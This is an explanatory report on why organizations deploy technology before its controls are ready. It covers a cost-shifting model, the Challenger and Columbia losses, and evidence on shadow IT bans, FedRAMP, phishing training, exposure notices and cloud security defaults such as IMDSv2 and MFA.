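Executives can gain from adopting a fashionable technology even before it has improved the company's results. Wang (2010), in *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, studied 109 companies from the Fortune 500 lists of 1994 to 2003 that appeared in *Fortune*'s rankings of admired companies and reported their IT budgets in an annual survey. The study covered eight technologies and IT-based practices that had been fashionable for a time, including e-commerce, data warehouses and customer relationship management. Wang examined whether a company's reputation and its chief executive's pay were related to how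 much the company had invested a year earlier and how often the press had mentioned it alongside one of these technologies or practices that year.

| Increase in one year | Reputation the next year | Chief executive's salary and bonus the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% more articles naming both the company and a fashionable technology | 0.52% higher | About 0.27% higher |
| $1 million more invested in fashionable technologies | 0.66 points higher on a scale of 1 to 10 | About $45,000 higher |

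Press mentions were linked to reputation even for companies that had not invested in the technology, and investment was linked to pay regardless of how the company performed. Companies that invested more than their peers had worse financial results the next year but better ones by the third year.

These are associations, and they may arise because admired companies attract more press coverage and have more money to spend. The estimate of 0.66 reputation points per $1 million invested also cannot hold for large sums, since $14 million would take a company from the bottom of the scale to the top. Wang did not measure controls, so the study doesn't show whether fashionable companies neglected them.

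It does suggest that timing matters, because companies that adopted a technology after press coverage had peaked gained no reputation from doing so. An executive who waits two years for proper controls may therefore get the same system as everyone else without being admired for it.

Wang also found that most of the technologies stayed in use after the excitement passed, unlike fashionable management techniques such as total quality management (TQM), a method for steadily reducing defects. Repenning and Sterman cite a survey in which TQM fell from the third most used business tool in 1993 to the 14th in 1999, although studies had found that companies committed to it outperformed their competitors. A weekly log review is more like TQM than a data warehouse, because it lasts only as long as people keep doing it. A company may therefore keep the technology after losing interest in the routine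 meant to control it.

### A small model of the decision

The following model combines these incentives, using hypothetical numbers. A department can deploy a system now or wait until its controls are ready. Deploying now earns *b* a month. Without controls, the system has a probability *p* of a serious failure each month, and a failure costs *L* in total. The department bears a share *s* of this cost, and the rest falls on other departments, customers or the public. A department that considers only its own costs deploys at once if

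*b* > *s* × *p* × *L*

However, deploying benefits everyone taken together only if

*b* > *p* × *L*

Suppose the system earns $100,000 a month and has a 2% chance of failing each month, and a failure costs $10 million, of which the department bears 30%.

| Per month | For the department | For everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of deploying now | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected loss | $60,000 | $200,000 |
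| Net result | $40,000 gain | $100,000 loss |

The department deploys even though the expected loss of $200,000 is twice the $100,000 benefit. It has not misjudged the risk or broken a rule. It would wait only if it bore more than half the cost of a failure.

Competition makes waiting even less attractive. If *r* is what the department expects to lose to competitors for each month it waits, the department deploys when *b* + *r* > *s* × *p* × *L*. With *r* at $50,000, it would wait only if it bore more than 75% of the cost. With *r* at $100,000 or more, it would not wait even if it bore the whole cost. But much of *r* is not an overall loss, because rivals gain the customers the company loses. Most of *r* would also disappear if all the competitors waited, but no single company can arrange that.

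The same calculation helps explain why a postponed control may never be added. Suppose a control that removes the risk costs $80,000 a month. It would prevent $200,000 of expected losses, so it is worth having. But it would save the department only $60,000, so the department prefers to keep running the system without it.

Cost-shifting cannot explain every missing control, though. Even the department would benefit from buying a control that costs $5,000 a month, and some of the missing controls, such as access to the logs of GSA's bots, would probably have cost less. People may neglect cheap controls because they think failure is much less likely than it is. If the department put *p* at 0.1% instead of 2%, it would estimate its own expected loss at $3,000 a month and see no reason to spend $5,000.

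### Why a quiet record misleads

People who have used a system for a year without trouble tend to conclude that it is fairly safe, as some employees at the Dutch professional-services firm did about unapproved software. But if the chance of failure is 2% a month, the chance of a year without one is still 78% (0.98¹²), and the chance of at least one failure doesn't pass 50% until the 35th month.

A year without failure should therefore change a manager's estimate of the risk very little. Suppose the manager initially thinks a monthly failure risk of 2% and one of 0.2% are equally likely. The chance of a year without failure is 78% at the higher risk and 98% at the lower one. After such a year, the probability that the higher risk is the true one is 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.98), or about 45%, down from 50%. To rule out a 2% monthly risk with 95% confidence, one company would need more than 12 years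 without a failure.

Fifty companies with similar systems could gain the same amount of experience in three months if they told one another about their failures. But companies rarely do, and most incidents never become public.

The best-known example of this mistake is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past an O-ring, a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, but the shuttle had always come back.

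The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she expected to find managers who had knowingly broken rules, but the archives showed that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and consistently followed it. Vaughan called the problem the normalization of deviance, in which an organization gradually accepts departures from its own standards.

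Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why NASA did not recognize the warnings at the time. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. They did not expect very unusual damage to recur, and they came to see common damage as part of normal operation. NASA also had a schedule to keep and annual funding to secure. Senior officials reviewed every launch but relied on information from the project's own engineers, so the reviews confirmed the belief that it was safe to fly. In 2003, NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* after years of accepting another known problem, foam breaking off the fuel tank during launch.

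Richard Feynman, a physicist who helped investigate the *Challenger* accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. The shuttle had flown 24 times without such a loss. If the engineers were right, a record that good still had a 79% chance (0.99²⁴), so it gave the managers' estimate almost no support. Feynman compared the managers' reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

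NASA's standards had slipped as well. The usual rule in aviation was to count any crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure. After cracks appeared in the shuttle's blades, some argued that only a completely broken blade should count, and by that definition no engine had failed. GSA did something similar when it deleted monitoring rules it had never followed.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers treat near-misses, in which luck prevented a disaster, as successes and therefore feel safer afterwards. A company that finds one of its storage buckets was public, but sees no sign of theft, may decide that its cloud settings are not very dangerous when it should conclude that they are.

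The shuttle is an imperfect guide to ordinary companies. Researchers study *Challenger* because it ended in disaster, and they hear much less about organizations that tolerated a fault for years and were right to do so. NASA also inspected its boosters after each flight and argued over what it found, while in several cases from the four waves, including GSA's bots, nobody was checking for problems.

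### When adopting first is the better choice

The best reason to adopt first is that people often cannot know which controls they need until they have used the technology. A committee trying to imagine every failure in advance will probably prepare for some that never happen and miss others that do. Feynman's report gives good evidence of learning through use. The shuttle's main engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half of that time. Rockets in general also became more reliable with experience. About 1 in 25 solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, but Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for designs that had got past their early errors.

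Waiting can also cost more than the failures it prevents. If a failure in the model cost $1 million instead of $10 million, the expected loss would be $20,000 a month. A department that waited a year for controls would give up $1.2 million in benefits to avoid $240,000 in expected losses. Wang's results are consistent with this, since companies that invested in fashionable technology were doing better than their peers by the third year. And if every company waited for others to make the first mistakes, there would be no mistakes to learn from.

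The model can show how much learning would justify an early start when a failure costs the full $10 million. Let *W* be the number of months it takes to get working controls without using the system, and *T* the number of months it takes if the department deploys now and learns from experience. Suppose these controls remove the risk and cost little to run. Everyone together then gains from early deployment if

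*T* / *W* < *b* / (*p* × *L*)

With the original numbers, the right-hand side is one half. If developing controls before deployment would take 12 months, deploying at full scale first is worthwhile only if experience cuts that time to less than six months, which is possible but a lot to expect.

A small trial can be worthwhile even if the department learns much less from it. Suppose the department uses the system for a twentieth of the work, with a twentieth of the benefit and possible loss. The combined loss to everyone is then $5,000 a month during the trial instead of $100,000. The trial is worth running if it brings working controls forward by about 17 days in a year. Learning is therefore a strong reason to start early, but a much weaker reason to use the system widely from the start.

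It also assumes that someone will build the controls once experience has shown what they should be. Years after Amazon released its protection against stolen server credentials, many customers still did not enforce it, even though a lack of knowledge was no longer the obstacle.

Adopting first makes sense when the possible losses are small, reversible and easy to observe. Testing in stages can keep losses small. Feynman describes how makers of ordinary aircraft engines test materials first, then single parts such as bearings, and only then the whole engine. Faults found early are cheap to fix. NASA, by contrast, put the shuttle's engine together all at once, so finding a fault could mean losing an entire engine.

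Whether a loss is reversible depends on the data and on what the system is allowed to do. Cloudflare could replace the tokens stolen in the Drift thefts, but Capital One's customers could not change their dates of birth after its breach. An employee can correct a bot's errors before sending the payments it prepares, but the errors may be impossible to undo if the bot sends the payments itself.

If failures are hard to observe, early adopters take on the risk without learning from it. Shuttle engineers could not check the O-rings during a flight, but they could examine them afterwards. By contrast, a company that keeps no logs of what its bots do, or cannot see what an outside app does with its data, may run the system for years and learn little about its faults.

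A system that meets these conditions at the start may not meet them later. A successful trial usually leads to wider use, more data and broader permissions, which make a failure more damaging. If nobody reviews the controls at that point, a system that handles all of the company's payments may still have the safeguards of a trial that handled a few dozen.

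## What did bans, inventories and approved alternatives achieve?

Organizations tried many remedies in earlier waves, including bans, approval procedures, searches for unknown apps and staff training. Some of these raised coverage or shortened delays, but hardly any studies measured whether they reduced breaches or losses. For shadow IT, this is partly because much of the research is qualitative. Klotz and colleagues classified 59% of the works in their review that way, mostly interviews and case studies. Researchers can use these methods to learn why staff avoid a control, but not to count the incidents it prevented.

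### Bans and approval gates

The US Department of Defense (DoD) bans staff from handling nonpublic information on messaging services it doesn't control, with limited exceptions. In March 2025, after reports that the Secretary of Defense had used the messaging app Signal for official business, two senators asked the department's inspector general to examine whether staff followed such rules. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025) reviewed seven of the office's reports from 2021 to 2024 and found cases in which staff had broken the rules. The department had yet to complete 22 of the 48 recommendations in those reports.

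Some staff violated the ban when the pandemic began by using unauthorized video apps and their own laptops and phones, because parts of the department were not ready for so many people to work from home. The evaluators recommended that the department supply messaging tools that meet its needs. They also asked for a department-wide assessment of how much staff use outside services, but the responsible office agreed only to a smaller risk assessment and two questions in a future request for data. The seven reports describe individual cases, so they cannot show how well the ban works overall.

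A ban may also move use out of sight. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared Italy during its temporary ban on ChatGPT with an estimate of what would have happened without the ban. Individual productivity recovered fairly quickly. Italians searched more for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, and made more use of hard-to-block entry points to Tor, an anonymity network. An employer has more power over its staff than a country has over its residents, since it controls their laptops and can dismiss them. But if the employer blocks a site on the office network and staff switch to their phones, it loses the log entries that showed who was using the site.

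An approval gate is less strict than a ban, because staff can use a new service once somebody has checked it. The US government has run one for cloud services, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), since 2011. An independent assessor tests a service against a standard set of controls, and agencies can then reuse the results. The White House budget office requires agencies to use the program.

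Federal agencies used FedRAMP, the government's program for authorizing cloud services, more over time, but many also used services outside it. Their authorizations rose from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in June 2019, according to Route Fifty's *FedRAMP use grows, but not enough, GAO says* (2019). But 15 of the 24 agencies surveyed for the Government Accountability Office's audit *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) said they did not always use the program. The auditors identified 247 cloud services outside it, roughly one for every four authorizations, though the two counts may not be comparable.

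By April 2023, authorizations had risen by about another 60%, and nine agencies reported using unauthorized services, according to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024). The fall from 15 agencies to nine suggests better compliance, but the agencies reported the figures themselves, and an agency with one unauthorized service counts the same as an agency with fifty. The budget office had still not acted on GAO's recommendation to monitor compliance adequately.

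Authorization was also expensive, with estimates ranging from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. Suppliers had trouble finding an agency to sponsor them, and both suppliers and agencies complained of slow responses. An agency that needs a service this year therefore has a reason to skip the process. GAO's 2024 audit covered use, costs and obstacles, so it doesn't show whether authorized services suffered fewer breaches.

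### Finding unknown apps

A company can search for unapproved software in records it already keeps, each of which shows only part of the picture.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network logs | Web services that company computers contacted | Use on personal phones and home connections |
| Sign-on records | Apps that staff opened or connected with their company login | Apps with a separate password |
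| Expense reports | Paid subscriptions, including those on a department's card | Free apps |

The forgotten marketing chatbot described earlier would appear in the expense reports until somebody canceled it, but not in the sign-on records, because the five colleagues had made their own passwords. After the cancellation, its remaining link to the customer database would be visible mainly in the database's own settings. A company that combines all three records will find more than it would with any one, but it can still miss a free app on an employee's phone.

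Discovery tools give a more complete count of the apps in use, so measured coverage may fall when a company first uses one. The gap shrinks only if somebody with the authority to close accounts then decides what to do about each app. Old credentials show how little detection can achieve alone. Datadog could count its customers' old access keys from their settings, so the keys could be found, but between 2023 and 2026 the share of AWS IAM users with a key more than three years old rose from 20% to 30%. Among Google Cloud's equivalent accounts for software, it rose from about 17% to 29%. In Microsoft's cloud, though, the share fell from a peak of about 17% in 2024 to about 13%.

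Organizations were still adding keys while they left old ones in place. In the 2026 data, 43% of AWS IAM users had a key created within the past year. The share of old keys can also rise because companies stop creating new ones, which would be good news, but that explanation doesn't fit these figures.

### What happens to a shadow system after discovery?

Between January 2015 and October 2016, researchers interviewed 29 people about shadow systems that management or the IT department had learned about. Their analysis, published in 2020, covers 27 systems at mostly medium-sized or large organizations based in Germany and Switzerland.

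The researchers looked for combinations of conditions shared by at least two systems with the same outcome. They considered how widely people used a system, how important its task was, how strict the IT rules were, and whether the business unit and the IT department trusted each other. They also recorded technical weaknesses, such as outdated software, and social ones, such as dependence on a single employee or an unreliable supplier.

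| Outcome | Systems | Conditions that recurred |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced by another system | 11 | Small system with both kinds of weakness; trust present in four cases and absent in five |
| Left openly with the business unit | 8 | Important task, no serious weaknesses, loose IT rules, little trust |
| Phased out with no replacement | 4 | Small system with both kinds of weakness, unimportant task, loose IT rules, little trust |
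| Taken over by the IT department | 4 | Widely used system, important task, no serious weaknesses, strict IT rules, little trust |

These combinations account for 22 of the 27 systems. The other five differed in at least one condition.

Organizations generally dropped systems that worked badly and kept those that worked well. They discontinued only two of the eight widely used systems, compared with 13 of the 19 small ones. This makes sense for the business, but a system can work well for its users and still expose customer data, so these decisions may not remove the most dangerous systems.

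One bank discovered that its marketing unit had built its own customer database, and added the database to its official list of applications. The IT department knew about the database from the list but had no power over it. IT wanted more control, but marketing blocked the change and kept developing the database with an outside consultant.

An IT services company had less trouble replacing an employee-built planning database that produced unreliable data. It involved the employee in creating the new system instead of treating them as an offender, so it could draw on their knowledge.

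The sample is small, and the researchers relied on one person's account for most systems. They could study only systems that people were willing to discuss, and they didn't follow those systems over time. They also didn't measure whether replacing a system or taking it over improved security or reduced losses.

There is little evidence that approved alternatives reduce the use of unapproved ones. The DoD case suggests that people break the rules when they lack a tool, but that supplying tools does not end the violations. The Dutch professional-services firm studied by van Acken and colleagues had an app store with approved software, trained new employees on its policy and blocked phones that lacked its management software. The firm still had every type of shadow IT. Shadow IT might have been more common without these measures, but the study had no earlier survey or similar firm for comparison.

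### Central sign-on

With central sign-on, also called federated login, employees log in to their company's identity system, which then confirms their identity to other services. When an employee opens AWS this way, AWS issues credentials that soon expire. The IT department can cut off a departing employee by closing one account instead of finding a separate password in each service. Nobody has to remember that cleanup, which is the step that failed with GSA's retired bots.

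Datadog's series on AWS customers is one of the few that measured the same control over several years:

| How people logged in to the AWS console | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated login only | 55% | 59% | 63% |
| Both methods | 22% | 20% | 18% |
| Separate AWS accounts (IAM users) only | 23% | 21% | 19% |

Coverage rose by four percentage points a year. At that rate, the remaining 37% of organizations would take about nine more years to switch. Progress may well slow, since the organizations that find switching easiest tend to go first. If the remaining share instead keeps shrinking by the same proportion, a little over 9% a year, it will take about seven years to halve.

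The figures count organizations, not people, so a company where one person out of a thousand still uses an old account falls into the "both" row. They come from sign-in logs, so they leave out accounts that nobody logs in to, although a thief with the password to such an account might still be able to use it. Datadog's customers may also change from year to year.

The series also covers only logins by people. Software often logs in with its own long-lived keys, so a company could have moved every employee to central sign-on while its programs still used keys from 2022. Among customers that use the automation service GitHub Actions with AWS, the share relying only on short-lived credentials for this work rose from 37% in 2024 to 54% in 2026. That share grew about twice as fast as federated login for people, though in a narrower group of organizations. Datadog did not measure whether customers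 who made either change had fewer breaches.

### Security training

The best field experiments on workplace security training concern phishing, in which attackers send deceptive emails to steal passwords or install malicious software. They show how much a common kind of training changes behavior at work, though they don't test whether a course would stop someone from using an unapproved app.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analyzes an eight-month experiment in 2023 with 19,789 employees of UCSD Health, a medical center in California. The center randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups and sent everyone simulated phishing emails. Employees who clicked the link saw a lesson in four of the groups and only an error page in the control group.

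On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Failure rates varied far more by email, from 1.8% for a message about an email password to 30.8% for one about vacation policy. An organization without a control group could easily mistake the effect of a less convincing email for the effect of training. Ho and colleagues also found no relationship between how recently employees had completed their compulsory annual training and how likely they were to click.

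Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed fewer than a quarter of them. Those who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but people willing to finish a lesson may already have been more careful.

Such a small improvement does little against an attacker who needs only one victim. Suppose each of 20 employees has a 14% chance of clicking, close to the control group's average across the ten emails. The chance that at least one clicks is 95% (1 − 0.86²⁰). If training cuts each person's chance to 12.3%, the chance of at least one click is still 93%.

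Other large studies are also discouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), an experiment with 14,000 employees over 15 months, found that voluntary training after a click did not help and may have made people more susceptible. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,341 university employees across 17 campaigns. Of the people who clicked on one email and saw the lesson, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who had not clicked. Most of this gap exists because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for that, Hydari and colleagues estimated that a click followed by a lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

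Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the study cannot separate the effect of the lesson from that of the click. The design of the page seemed to matter, since the increase largely disappeared when the page appealed to emotion or simple rules of thumb, or explicitly asked people to report suspicious emails. All three studies measured responses to simulated attacks, not real breaches.

### Notices to owners of exposed systems

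A notice sent to a system's owner describes what is wrong with that particular system, so it requires much less of the owner than general training does. The results of such notices have varied widely.

| Study | Problem | Fixed after a notice | Fixed without a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maass and colleagues | Website broke a privacy rule | 57% in about two months | 9% |
| *Keys on Doormats* | Website exposed a secret key | 50% removed and 26% disabled in 14 days | About 10% removed in a month |
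| Vallet and Monnier | Serious weakness at a maritime organization | 52% in eight months | 54% |

The strongest evidence comes from a randomized experiment. In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020) contacted owners of German websites that used Google Analytics but did not shorten visitors' IP addresses as data protection law required. The experiment covered 4,754 sites, including a control group. Among owners who received an email from computer scientists describing a privacy problem, 33.9% fixed it, compared with 76.3% of those who received a letter from a university law group describing it as a legal violation.

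The notices went out under favorable conditions. The researchers looked up every address by hand, sent reminders and offered a tool for checking the repair. The repair was simple, and owners had no reason to refuse it. The researchers also acknowledged that the setting has only a limited effect on real privacy, so the notices probably prevented little harm even though they raised coverage a great deal.

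*Keys on Doormats* (2026) dealt with a more dangerous problem, secret keys that websites had published by mistake. After the researchers sent notices, the number of exposed keys fell from 1,405 to 706 in two weeks. But deleting a key from a page doesn't disable it, so anyone who has copied it can still use it. The number of working keys fell only from 1,175 to 865. By day 172 it was down to 660, but the number of keys on public pages had climbed back to 1,019, probably because developers published some of them again. The notices almost certainly led many owners to act sooner, although the study compared the results with earlier trends, not with a randomized control group.

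Vallet and Monnier (2026), in *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector*, scanned 129 organizations and sent reports for 43 of their internet domains. Eight months later, about half of the serious problems had gone, both at organizations that received reports and at those that did not. Without the comparison group, the reports would have looked successful. The groups were small and not random, so the reports may still have had a modest effect.

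Notices had little visible effect in health care either. For *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026), researchers emailed warnings about 5,806 exposed systems to 550 addresses, many of which belonged to hosting companies that would have to pass the message on. After four weeks, 3,004 systems that handle medical images were no longer publicly accessible, but the total number of exposed systems had barely changed, presumably because new systems had appeared or old ones had moved to new addresses.

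Whether a warning reached the right person seems to explain part of the difference between these results. *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that hosting companies often don't enforce repairs and that outsiders struggle to identify website owners at scale. But even a direct warning about sensitive data may not be enough. Cable and colleagues told ten organizations that their public storage buckets appeared to expose material such as passports and customer invoices. Six replied, and five of the ten buckets stayed public.

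## Did safer default settings close the gap?

A safer default setting protects customers who do nothing, whereas a warning works only if the owner of the exposed system acts on it. In cloud computing, safer defaults raised coverage faster among new systems than among old ones. The evidence that they also reduced harm is stronger for logins than for storage or servers.

Most of the cloud figures below come from Datadog's yearly measurements of its own customers' settings. The study covered just over 600 organizations in 2022 and thousands in later years, so changes in the figures may partly reflect a different mix of customers.

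### Six years of IMDSv2

When AWS released IMDSv2, its protection against the theft of server credentials, in 2019, it left customers to enforce it themselves.

| Year | Servers that enforced IMDSv2 |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 7% |
| 2023 | 21% |
| 2024 | 32% |
| 2025 | About half |

In its 2022 study, Datadog blamed the low figure on a lack of secure defaults. Enforcement then tripled in a year, according to Datadog (2023). The 2025 figure in the last row is less certain, because Tafani-Dereeper reports that "one in two" servers enforced IMDSv2 without specifying whether this is a share of all servers or an average across organizations. If it is an average across organizations, progress had almost stopped, since that average had already reached 47% in 2024.

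AWS changed the default in stages, and its *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) lists most of them. Each stage covered only some of the ways to start a new server.

| Date | Change | New servers it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Publishers of machine images could mark an image as IMDSv2-only | Those started from a marked image |
| March 2023 | Amazon's own version of Linux used IMDSv2 by default | Those running the new version |
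| November 2023 | The "Quick Start" option on AWS's website used only IMDSv2 | Those that staff started this way |
| March 2024 | Customers could make IMDSv2 the default for a whole account, one region at a time | Those in accounts where somebody turned this on |
| Mid-2024 (planned) | Newly released types of server would use only IMDSv2 by default | Those of the new types |

A machine image is the template from which a server starts, including its operating system. In a proposal to mark its own images, the Fedora Project, which publishes a free version of Linux, noted that servers start with both versions of the metadata service on unless the image is marked. A customer's default therefore depended partly on what the image's publisher had decided. Even the account-wide setting that AWS (2024) announced was off until an administrator turned it on.

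In September 2024, Datadog found that 42% of servers started in the previous two weeks enforced IMDSv2, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. Most of the newer servers still accepted the older, less safe version nearly five years after IMDSv2 came out. Microsoft and Google enforced similar protections by default in their clouds.

Many AWS customers could have enforced IMDSv2 without much trouble. In the same data, 70% of servers had used only IMDSv2 during the previous two weeks, although only 32% enforced it. Turning off the old version on all of that 70% would have more than doubled the share enforcing IMDSv2. But two weeks is a short test, since a program that runs once a month might still need the old version.

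The remaining servers are harder to move. Datadog's *From Detection to Enforcement* (2024) divides the work into four stages: finding the programs that still use the old version, identifying their owners, updating the programs, and enforcing the new version. AWS counts old-style requests for each server, but if several programs share a server, the count doesn't show which one made the requests. If nobody recorded who owns a program, staff may have to trace it to its source code and ask whoever last changed it. Datadog sells a tool for this work, so it benefits from describing the work as difficult, but Slack and other companies have also published accounts of their migrations.

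### How fast a default can spread

A default that applies only to new systems spreads as customers replace their old ones. Suppose a share *c* of systems has the protection when the default changes. Each month, customers replace a share *r* of all systems, and a share *q* of the replacements has the protection, where *q* is less than 100% because some customers switch the protection off.

After *t* months, a share (1 − *r*)^*t* of the original systems is still running, with coverage *c*. The rest are replacements, with coverage *q*. Total coverage is therefore

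C(*t*) = *q* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*] + *c* × (1 − *r*)^*t*

which simplifies to

C(*t*) = *q* − (*q* − *c*)(1 − *r*)^*t*

The table uses hypothetical values of 95% for *q* and 10% for *c*.

| Months after the change | Coverage if customers replace 5% a month | Coverage if customers replace 0.5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 49% | 15% |
| 36 | 82% | 24% |
| 60 | 91% | 32% |

The distance to the final 95% halves about every 13 or 14 months with fast replacement, but takes more than 11 years to halve with slow replacement. The same default can therefore look like a success in one company and a failure in another, even if nobody in either company decides anything about it.

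Most large organizations have both kinds of system. If half the servers follow the fast column and half the slow one, overall coverage reaches 53% after three years but only 62% after five. Coverage rises quickly while customers replace the short-lived servers, then levels off because the remaining servers stay in use for years. Houston Hopkins, a cloud security specialist quoted in Datadog's 2024 study, predicted that IMDSv2 enforcement would soon plateau.

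Replacing old servers also cannot raise coverage above *q*, the share of new servers that have the protection. If *q* is 42%, as it was for IMDSv2 in 2024, replacing every old server would bring coverage only to 42%. This limit stays low when a vendor changes the default for one way of creating servers but not the others.

Changing existing systems raises *c* instead. Suppose the vendor in the example also turns the protection on for old systems that don't appear to need the previous version, which lifts *c* from 10% to 70%. Coverage after 36 months would be 74% instead of 24% with slow replacement, and 91% instead of 82% with fast replacement. Updating existing systems therefore adds much more coverage where systems are replaced slowly.

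The formula assumes that the number of systems stays the same and that nobody fixes an old one voluntarily. If a company adds many new servers, its coverage percentage will rise faster than the formula predicts, but its old servers will be no safer.

### Public storage at AWS and Azure

AWS and Microsoft both changed their storage defaults in 2023. AWS's *Heads-Up* announced that Block Public Access would be on for all new S3 buckets from April. *Azure Storage updating some default security settings on new accounts* (Chakraborti, 2023) announced that new storage accounts would stop allowing anonymous access by default. The change took effect in September for accounts created through Azure's website and in November for those created by other means. Neither company changed the settings on existing storage.

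| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS buckets with a full public access block | 73% | 79% |
| AWS buckets that were public | 1.5% | 1.48% |
| Azure containers in accounts that block public access | Not given | 42% |
| Azure containers that were public | 5% | 2.6% |

The share of public containers in Azure roughly halved, while the share of public buckets at AWS barely changed. One reason is that Datadog collected the 2023 data around October, about six months after AWS's change but before most of Microsoft's, so the 2023 column already includes any early effect at AWS. Datadog's 2022 figure of 2% isn't a usable baseline because it uses a broader definition of a public bucket.

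AWS also had less to gain from its April 2023 change. It had offered Block Public Access since 2018 and already turned it on for buckets that customers created through its website. The change mattered only for buckets created by scripts and other programs. A developer who wants a script to create a public bucket can add an instruction that removes the block.

The block seems to have spread mostly to buckets that would have stayed private anyway. A full block prevents exposure, so the public buckets must be among those without one. In 2023, 1.5% of all buckets were public and 27% had no full block, so about 5.6% of the unblocked buckets were public (1.5 / 27). A year later, only 21% of buckets had no full block, but 1.48% were still public, so the public share of unblocked buckets rose to 7.0% (1.48 / 21).

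In Azure, the same calculation gives 4.5% for 2024 (2.6 / 58). If no containers had a block in 2023, the earlier figure was 5%, and the spread of the block explains nearly all the improvement. But if a quarter already had one, the earlier figure was 6.7% (5 / 75), and customers must also have closed or deleted many public containers for other reasons. Microsoft's new default probably helped, but its effect cannot be measured from these data.

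Some of the remaining public buckets are probably public on purpose, since Datadog excludes only those that customers set up as websites. Tafani-Dereeper reported that use of public access blocks at cloud providers was leveling off by 2025. None of these studies measured whether the new defaults reduced data theft.

### Where the risky setting is still the default

The share of users with an AWS access key more than three years old rose while IMDSv2 was spreading to more servers. Companies eventually replace their servers, and the new ones may start with a safer setting. Access keys never expire, so a company may never have an occasion to replace them. Programs also keep working with an old key and may stop if an administrator deletes it.

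Datadog (2025) found that 59% of AWS users had a key more than a year old, almost the same as a year earlier. The equivalent shares fell from 62% to 55% at Google Cloud and from 46% to 40% in Microsoft's Entra ID. The 2022 study found 13-year-old keys for the "root" user, which has unlimited control of an AWS account.

In the formula, *r* is very low for keys, and *q* is no better than *c* because new keys don't expire either. Administrators can block the creation of new keys, but they have to set up that rule themselves, and it doesn't affect keys already in use.

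Google's cloud has had a similar problem with permissions. Its servers can run under a default account that may have much broader access than they need. In 2024, a third of Google Cloud servers had sensitive permissions through this account, down from 37% a year earlier. AWS's managed Kubernetes service, which runs groups of packaged programs, leaves audit logs off by default. More than one in four of these groups had no logs, so their owners would struggle to reconstruct what an intruder did.

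Customers sometimes start using optional protections quickly, but adoption can look much slower when measured by how much of the company a control covers. A data perimeter is a rule that accepts valid credentials only from trusted accounts or networks, which makes a stolen key less useful. In its 2026 study, Datadog found that 55% of AWS organizations had one, up from 40% a year earlier. However, Datadog counted an organization if even one policy contained such a rule, and it began counting some new kinds of rule that year. Only 2.3% of organizations used the main organization-wide method, up from 0.7%.

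### A second factor at login

The best evidence that defaults reduce harm comes from multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second factor besides the password. Microsoft made MFA available to organizations in 2014. *Introducing security defaults* (Weinert, 2020), written by Microsoft's head of identity security, admits that marketing MFA had achieved little. By the most optimistic measure, only about 9% of organizational users had ever used it to log in.

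In October 2019, Microsoft began turning on "security defaults" for new organizations, which required everyone in them to register for MFA. By January 2020, the defaults were on for more than 60,000 new organizations, and more than 5,000 older ones had opted in. Only a few hundred had opted out, mostly to use another, more flexible Microsoft system. Customers who had not chosen MFA themselves were apparently willing to keep it once it was on.

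Weinert (2022) reported in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* that security defaults protected more than 30 million organizations, which had 80% fewer compromises than Microsoft's customers as a whole. This was not an experiment, and the protected organizations were mostly new. Some may have been trial accounts with little worth stealing. But the comparison group included the protected organizations, which makes the difference look smaller than it was.

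Google did something similar with personal accounts. *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reports that Google automatically turned on a second login step for more than 150 million people and then saw 50% fewer compromised accounts among them. The comparison was with people who were not enrolled (9to5Google, 2022). Neither source describes how Google chose whom to enroll, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

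These results are much smaller than the figure Microsoft usually quotes. Weinert wrote in 2022 that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts lacked MFA. But if only 9% of users had MFA, 91% of hacked accounts would lack it even if it did nothing. If both figures describe the same accounts, the relative risk with MFA is (0.1 / 9) / (99.9 / 91), or about 0.01, which is still a 99% reduction. But this compares people who chose MFA, or whose employers did, with everybody else. The reductions of 50% and 80% come from people whose provider turned it on for them, so they are a better guide to what a default achieves.

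Organizations that had joined Microsoft's service before October 2019 did not get the new default for more than two and a half years. In 2022, Microsoft began to extend it to those that had never changed their security settings, which together had an estimated 60 million accounts. It started with organizations that didn't use older login software, which cannot handle MFA. Administrators could accept the change, postpone it for up to 14 days or opt out.

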